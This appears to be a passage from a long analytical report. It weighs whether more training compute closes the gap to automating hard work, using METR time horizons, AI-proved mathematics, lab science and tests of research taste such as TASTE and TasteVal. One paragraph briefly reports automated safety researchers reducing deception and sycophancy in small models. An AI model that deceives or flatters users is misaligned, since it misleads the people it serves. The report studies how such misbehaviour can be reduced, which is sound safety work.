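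Other figures also suggest that random slips explain only part of the failures. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60 percent that would be expected if the runs were independent. A model that always fails at a task lacks something the task requires, which may or may not be compute.

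### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025. METR reasoned that agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

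METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow ones than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian report that each task typically had about four human attempts, and that METR relied on an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks without a valid measurement.

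METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits the curve above to the results. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. According to METR (2026), the horizon at any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one. This was roughly the case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 study. Epoch AI puts that model's horizons at about an hour for 50 percent success and 15 minutes for 80 percent. The same curve implies a horizon of less than a minute for 99 percent, though METR warns that measuring such high success rates would require many more short tasks.

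METR first found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time lower, at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cautioned against taking the 12-hour figure literally because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the task suite, and METR labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

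METR needed longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which it published on November 20, 2026, includes results on them. The new tasks take people far longer than the old ones by METR's estimates, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The models did less well on tasks that required judgment.

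### Time horizon against training compute

These doubling times can be set beside Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year.

| Doubling time of the time horizon | Yearly growth of the time horizon | Yearly growth of training compute | Orders of magnitude of compute per tenfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 3.3-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 |
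| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 |

If training compute had to rise in proportion to the time horizon, and nothing else changed, the last column would read 1. One of the actual figures is above 1 and the other is below. Adding the yearly doubling in algorithmic efficiency that Davidson reported raises them to 1.9 and 1.0. Overall growth in compute has therefore been roughly large enough to support proportionally longer lessons, and the growth rates alone do not refute the multiplication argument.

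But for most of this period, developers instead used the compute mainly to train larger models on more text, with feedback at every word. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has since added longer lessons, but nothing close to what the argument requires. With the invented numbers above, 10¹¹ lessons of 40 hours each would take 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as Grok 4's training run. Models now finish tasks of about that length without such training. For software, at least, the time horizon has grown far beyond the training horizon, so the strict version of the argument looks wrong.

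The distance left to cover is also shorter than 7.5 orders of magnitude. A working year is about seven million times as long as a second, a difference of 6.9 orders of magnitude, and a model with a week-long horizon has covered 5.2 of them. The remaining factor of 50 would take 20 months at the latest doubling time and a little over three years at the older one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would grow by 1.7 to 3.3 orders of magnitude over those periods. That is far less than the multiplication argument implies, but still a large part of a gap that Davidson put at four orders of magnitude.

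This estimate assumes that the trend continues and that compute drives it, and neither is certain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four statistical models fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Time horizons may also have grown because of better training methods, or because developers let models use more computation on each task. ryan_greenblatt noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps by August 2025, which makes a simple link between compute and time horizon harder to defend.

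### Beyond tidy software tasks

A time horizon in one domain can be a poor guide to the time horizon in another. Epoch AI cites its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, who applied similar reasoning to chess and estimated that computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, and today's would have horizons of decades. The conversion from chess ratings into human time is speculative, but a machine that could match a day of a person's thinking about chess still could not do a minute of most office work.

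AI systems also fail at many tasks that people finish quickly. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best systems completed a little over 40 percent of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, while people completed about 73 percent, in a median time of under two minutes. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. This evidence supports the first premise of the long-tail argument, that tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but it doesn't show that compute causes the differences. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

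Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR scored its original tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as an environment that changes during the work or results that no program can score, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's human completion times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, so an employee who knows the code may finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

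The AI may simply lack context. People still write emails themselves, even though most take well under an hour. Epoch AI attributes this to the AI not knowing the sender's schedule, what two colleagues agreed in a meeting, or whether the sender wants a job on offer.

AI companies' own records show that agents can perform unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) described how well agents do the work of its researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

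Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such records to estimate time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. Horizons on METR's scale, which Naam inferred from the models' scores on other benchmarks, were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of this difference may come from impossible requests. If more than a fifth of the tasks in a company's records are impossible, no model can reach 80 percent overall. Even so, a factor of 30 would shorten a horizon of one working week to little more than an hour.

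Equal steps on METR's scale also aren't equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore overstates how much the models improved. Nguyen and Fithian's time-horizon estimates for the strongest models nearly match the standard ones, but they see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty should stay the same beyond the longest tasks in the data. If difficulty levels off for tasks longer than a week, AI could automate year-long projects soon after week-long ones, but if it climbs steeply, the estimate of 1.7 to 3.3 orders of magnitude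 is too low.

People succeeded at almost all four-second tasks but only about half of the hour-long ones, partly because some lacked the right expertise or gave up early. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that holding AI to the same success rate at every task length therefore understates how quickly it is approaching human performance.

Estimates of how long tasks take people are least certain for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either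 direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, a bias that might change the doubling time. Stronger programmers would finish those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy ones would have. The long tasks would then be longer than METR's figures suggest, and time horizons would have grown faster than its chart shows.

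## New research as a test of what is hard

AI has already proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, though the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected machines to master mathematics research later than surgery. Original research seemed a natural candidate for the last task that AI would take over, because a hard problem can occupy people for longer than any project METR has timed, and no one can show a model a solution that no one has found. Whether AI will advance as quickly in other kinds of research depends on what made the mathematical proofs possible.

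### From olympiad problems to open problems

Google DeepMind used FunSearch, published in December 2023, to search for large cap sets. These are collections of points on a grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. A language model wrote short programs to build such sets, an ordinary program scored them, and the best ones went back to the model as a starting point for more attempts. In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

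The table lists the main results before 2026. Lean, in the last column, is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

| System | Result | What people supplied | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | A larger cap set | The problem, a scoring program and most of the surrounding code | Direct calculation |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Four of six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students | Translations of the problems into formal language | Lean for AlphaProof, and expert scoring |
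| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49 | The problem and a scoring program | Direct calculation |
| Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025) | Five of six olympiad problems each, enough for gold | The problems in ordinary language | Expert graders |

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found new results, but only where a program could score each attempt. The olympiad systems wrote complete proofs, but the organisers had already proved the statements. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, a guest on Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, still thought an olympiad gold medal was a good baseline for the hardest mathematics AI could do.

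That baseline was soon out of date. In May, an OpenAI model resolved Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a test called First Proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems gave a passing answer, according to Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

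In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for some 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof in 88 hours. A different model then took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

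It is hard to say how much this success owed to other people's work. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using AI heavily, and made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of solved Millennium problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its researchers and agents never saw the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. At the least, OpenAI had reason to think such a problem was within reach, and earlier generations did not.

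The October release needed much less direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, and that most of the results came from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

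Solving many open problems would be weak evidence if they had stayed open mainly through neglect. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems that Erdős posed, suspected that modern techniques could solve many of the obscure ones. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 Erdős problems moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, before the 2026 wave, though some of the solutions were years old.

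djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reduced this difficulty by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 fell in six months during the wave of AI results, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Some of the new solutions came from AI alone and others from people who relied heavily on it. Mentions measure fame, not difficulty, but a problem that hundreds of papers discuss has probably not lacked attention.

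djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. A machine might find these through patient search, without much insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21 percent, in the October release.

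### What three of the proofs established

The result on matrix multiplication is the easiest to compare with earlier work. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. AlphaEvolve's method saves one multiplication in 49, and applying it repeatedly to larger matrices gives an exponent of only about 2.79.

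OpenAI proved in 2026 that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the two halves of the proof. The first half, from October, shows that some method reaches 9/4. Several mathematicians have reproved this in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an account for other researchers.

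The second half, from November, shows that no method can do better. If a faster method existed, it could repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. Lean proofs cover the exponent itself. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, perhaps the best-known open problem in computer science.

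Scott Aaronson also co-proposed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture applies to formulas that take a long string of yes-or-no inputs and return a number between 0 and 1. It says that if such a formula is simple and its output varies appreciably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on the result (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

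A formula of that kind gives the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes. An ordinary computer can read the most influential input, then the most influential one that remains, and soon estimate what the quantum computer would answer. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers, is unaffected because it exploits a repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have.

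The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with its own research system. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) identifies the system's underlying model only as a non-public one from Anthropic. According to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system completed the proof on the third day of the run and then improved it twice, and every version passed Lean's checks. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case began preparing a shorter version for other mathematicians.

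People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes below x can stray from a standard estimate. OpenAI's October release had limited the error to roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis lowers that limit to roughly x^(1/2). If x is 10¹⁶, the first limit is around 10¹⁴ and the second around 10⁸.

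Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20 after months of work with Claude, the company's model. He started with an easier setting, then moved to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his account, Claude made a key suggestion towards the end of the argument. According to Williams, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

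Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checking took about a day, but understanding the argument will take far longer.

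### How far the theorems were from office work

AI developers have not disclosed how much training compute these models used, but the trend gives a rough figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 could draft emails, summarise documents and answer routine customer questions. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and growth of fivefold a year would bring the largest run to about 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. That is around 160 times as much as GPT-4, or 2.2 orders of magnitude more. If algorithms also doubled in efficiency every year, they would add about one more order of magnitude, for a total increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

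If that is right, the distance from some routine office tasks to some of the hardest theorems is less than Davidson's best guess for the entire compute gap. The distance could be even smaller, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the models behind the proofs were as large as the trend implies. It could also be larger, because OpenAI's record of prediction errors suggests that effective compute has grown faster in 2026 than the older rates imply. It would also be larger if the starting point were below GPT-4.

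The estimate starts from the first office tasks AI could do, not the last. In the same month that OpenAI determined the matrix exponent, its agents were still failing at most complex coding tasks for the systems that run its models. On Davidson's landscape, some ordinary-looking work must therefore be higher than theorems that mathematicians couldn't prove for half a century. This is evidence against placing research as a whole at the top of the tail, but it doesn't make the tail shorter.

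It also doesn't show that compute was what GPT-4 lacked. Between GPT-4 and the 2026 models, developers added a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Davidson's method counts this as better algorithms, but a developer who had only scaled up GPT-4's training on ordinary text might have needed far more than 3.3 orders of magnitude, or might never have reached the same theorems.

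Companies have disclosed more about the cost of running the models. They measure output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes.

| Work in 2026 | Tokens | Approximate cost at public prices | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, around the start of August | Not given | $2,000 in total | Prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 130 billion | $6.5 million | Directed the agents |
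| 372 problems, October | 1 to 20 million per result | $100 to $1,000 per result | Mostly a single prompt |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, instead reads it as the price of each result, and notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much it spent on failures. The Navier–Stokes cost is a share of Willison's estimate of $15 million for all the problems the agents attempted.

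Failed attempts also raise the cost per solution in the October figures. The model fully solved about 234 of some 4,000 problems, or 6 percent. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

Mathematics does seem to have its own tail of hard tasks. The Navier–Stokes proof used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as a typical October result, though OpenAI may have used far more agents than it needed, so the true requirement could be lower. Even this run used little compute compared with training. If we assume the model performed 10¹² FLOP per token, writing 130 billion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1/4,000 of Grok 4's training compute. Reading the agents' messages would add to this.

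### Why proofs are a favourable case

Williams raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. The main reason to take this seriously is that mathematics is verifiable. During training, a program can reward correct answers millions of times without a human grader. During a search, it can discard failures, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is still useful. A program can also check the final proof without anyone understanding it. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thought that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human, though Lean had already certified some.

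Formal checking can't be the whole explanation. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof when OpenAI released them, so the model must often have produced sound arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. But a checker does help catch errors. The three withdrawn manuscripts were all unformalised, and according to Maier, the problem was a mistaken plus or minus sign.

In mathematics, someone had also stated each conjecture precisely and judged it worth proving before AI attempted it, so these results provide little evidence about AI's research taste, its ability to choose a promising question.

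Software security provides a test outside mathematics, because a researcher can usually confirm a flaw by exploiting it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people and AI were reporting more vulnerabilities in 2026, but that reports of more severe ones generally grew more slowly. Lists of vulnerabilities that attackers had used grew much more slowly than lists of all known ones. Easy checking evidently speeds up important discoveries less than minor ones, although the lists of used vulnerabilities also depend on which flaws attackers choose.

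### Where experiments set the pace

In the natural sciences, AI can produce a plausible idea in hours, but someone has to test whether it is true. In February 2025, Google described an "AI co-scientist" that took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis matched what José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had found but not yet published. The system had been given some of the group's earlier work, which may have pointed it towards the answer. The hypothesis could be confirmed immediately only because the group had already spent years on the experiments.

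Other ideas have needed new laboratory work. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design about 300 complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Laboratory tests confirmed that 16 of the designs produced working viruses. A success rate of about 5 percent is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates at once, but it would be much less useful if each test took a year.

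An experiment can confirm that a material designed by AI has roughly the intended property without establishing that the material is new. In work published in January 2025, researchers used MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for designing materials, to propose materials with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. They made one and measured its stiffness at 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that it matched a compound that had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

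Results take longest to check in drug development. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on it. The molecule was ready for preclinical testing in early 2021. Results from a trial of 71 patients appeared in June 2025, over four years later. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could exhale about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could exhale about 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish whether the drug works, and a larger one will take years more.

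Automated laboratories can shorten the wait for experimental results in some fields. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. The model proposed mixtures, robots tested them, and the results guided the next round. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, so the gain came from plentiful data as well as good ideas.

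Theoretical physics is more like mathematics. Also in February 2026, physicists working with OpenAI published a formula for how gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, interact in a case that most textbooks treat as impossible. The physicists worked out the simplest cases by hand, GPT-5.2 guessed the general formula, and another version of the model proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists could check the formula by calculation, without a particle accelerator. The speed of progress therefore seems to depend more on how easily results can be checked than on whether the field is mathematics or science.

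Slow experiments don't necessarily widen the compute gap, however. Davidson's definitions cover cognitive tasks, such as choosing an experiment and interpreting the result, but not waiting 12 weeks for patients to respond. AI could do all of a biologist's thinking while clinical trials still limited how fast cures arrived. The gap widens only if AI needs the results of many more experiments to learn to choose and interpret them well, and if extra training compute can substitute for those results. Where it can't, AI's progress depends on how quickly laboratories can produce the missing data.

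## Judgment where feedback is slow or unclear

Choosing which drug to test is a cognitive task, and an experienced researcher may do it well without being able to explain how. Such skill is called tacit. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) uses this remark to explain which work had resisted computers. Programmers had to write out every step a computer would follow, so computers took over bookkeeping and other work with explicit rules. Computers made much less progress on tasks where people follow rules they can't state, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph.

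Machine learning changed this because a developer with enough examples no longer has to state the rules. A model can learn to identify birds from labelled photographs, and language models learned to write persuasive paragraphs from ones people had already written. But the developer still needs examples of good work, or some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Both are hard to get when results take years to appear, as they do when a company hires a chief executive. They are even harder to get when no result ever shows whether a decision was right. If a laboratory can fund only one of two projects, nobody finds out what the other would have produced.

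### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment on AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The proposals for each question went to four of the researchers, who scored them alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

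At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher had that confidence and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice in 77 percent of these pairs.

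The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. The others did about as well as guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If all 19 had guessed, the odds of at least one reaching 60 percent would have been roughly even, so Fable 5's lead may be luck.

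Newer models have not done better. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem two months earlier, but whatever produced that advance did not visibly improve its judgment of safety proposals.

An important weakness of the test is that it compares models with expert opinion, which could be wrong, and not with what happened when someone carried out the projects. The experts' advantage was also measured on pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference. Researchers barely agreed with each other on ordinary pairs, so they may not share a skill there that the models lack.

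*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals in four fields with the papers that human researchers published in those fields in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature as it stood in 2025. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models were not simply having different good ideas.

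The reviewers also found that AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Readers can judge presentation immediately, but success becomes clear only after months of work. This pattern is consistent with models learning best from qualities that people can recognise immediately, though the reviewers were only predicting success.

An earlier project, *TastyBench*, asked models to predict which of two papers would gather citations faster. They were bad at this too, but the project's researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of research quality.

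METR's November 2026 update also included judgment tests. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. The ratings suggest progress, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

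### Judgment with a quick score

Models do much better when they can try something, see the result and choose again. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI development and interpret the results. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI coder, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The model then proposes another, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

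The test has eight tasks, which include selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same coder and the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for the models, measured as

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed

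for the same score. Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. A multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours a score that took the expert 40.

The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Their final scores, regardless of how long they took, have doubled about every 15 months throughout. So models have become much quicker at matching experts without pulling ahead of them at the same pace. This could happen if scores level off late in a run, because a slightly better choice of experiments would then save many hours but add little to the final score.

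Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. They also gave the models the problem, so the test leaves out deciding which problems are worth solving. In their tasks, a model that picks a poor experiment can learn from it and try another, whereas in TASTE it has to choose between two proposals without seeing how either would turn out.

AI agents working as safety researchers at Anthropic showed the same strength in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had them look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each kind of misbehaviour was measurable, so the agents could check whether a method worked. AI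 can therefore do some safety research better than experienced people and still be poor at judging which safety research to do.

### Results that come late but are clear

Forecasting and medical diagnosis also require judgment that experts struggle to explain, and AI now does well at both. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus between May and August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats this as a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

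*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) tested Microsoft AI's diagnostic system and generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. Published cases have usually been diagnosed eventually, so these results are weaker evidence about patients whose illness nobody can identify, or about deciding what treatment a patient would want.

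In both fields, the answer may take weeks or months to arrive, but hardly anyone disputes it. Developers can also avoid most of the wait by testing a system on old cases and questions, if it hasn't already seen the answers.

| Work | How people learn whether the choice was good | Best AI result compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment in AI development | A test score within hours | Better |
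| Reducing measurable misbehaviour in models | A measurement after each attempt | Better |
| Diagnosing simulated patients | A diagnosis already on record | Better |
| Forecasting world events | The event happens or doesn't | About equal |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Other people's opinions | Worse |
| Choosing between safety proposals | Other people's opinions | Worse |

Slow feedback therefore seems to be less of an obstacle than unclear feedback. The comparison is rough because the tests use different models and kinds of expert. Some decisions, such as hiring a chief executive, also don't fit neatly into any one row. The company's later results are on record, but they depend on many other things too, and no one can see how another candidate would have done.

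### Whether more compute would help

Letting a model think longer helps a little. In a version of their paper with fuller results, Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5's agreement with researchers rose from 48 percent at its lowest reasoning effort to 60 percent at its highest. When the model scored each proposal separately, agreement rose from 46 to 58 percent. No other model improved in both versions of the test.

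Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that they often used the examples to work out shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. When good work is hard to define, a model learning from examples can pick up the labellers' habits without learning to recognise good work.

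Some of the errors had simple causes. When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Changing the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Better training or a different prompt might correct faults like these without a larger model.

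The resources needed for feedback differ enormously between the two kinds of research judgment. The ten researchers in TASTE spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing proposals, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs. At that rate, a million labelled pairs would take 500 working years. In TasteVal, the feedback comes from running computations. Even at full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 40 hours, so a million runs of that length would use less than a third of the compute that trained Grok 4, excluding the compute used by the AI researcher and coder. A developer with more chips can therefore get more feedback on AI experiments, but the chips don't give it more safety researchers to judge proposals.

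Extra compute could still help indirectly if training on problems with checkable answers also improved judgment elsewhere. METR's ratings of evaluation designs are some evidence that it does, since models improved during a year when developers concentrated on programming and mathematics. The flat results on TASTE are evidence against it. Naam also reports that between June and October 2026 the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest.

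None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on checkable problems, because successive models differ in many other ways. A better experiment would take two copies of one model, train only one of them on checkable problems, and give both the same judgment test. If that training also improved judgment, a large enough training run might eventually produce good judgment about research proposals, and the compute gap would include the compute used in that run. If it didn't, AI might master such judgment late for lack of reliable assessments rather than compute.

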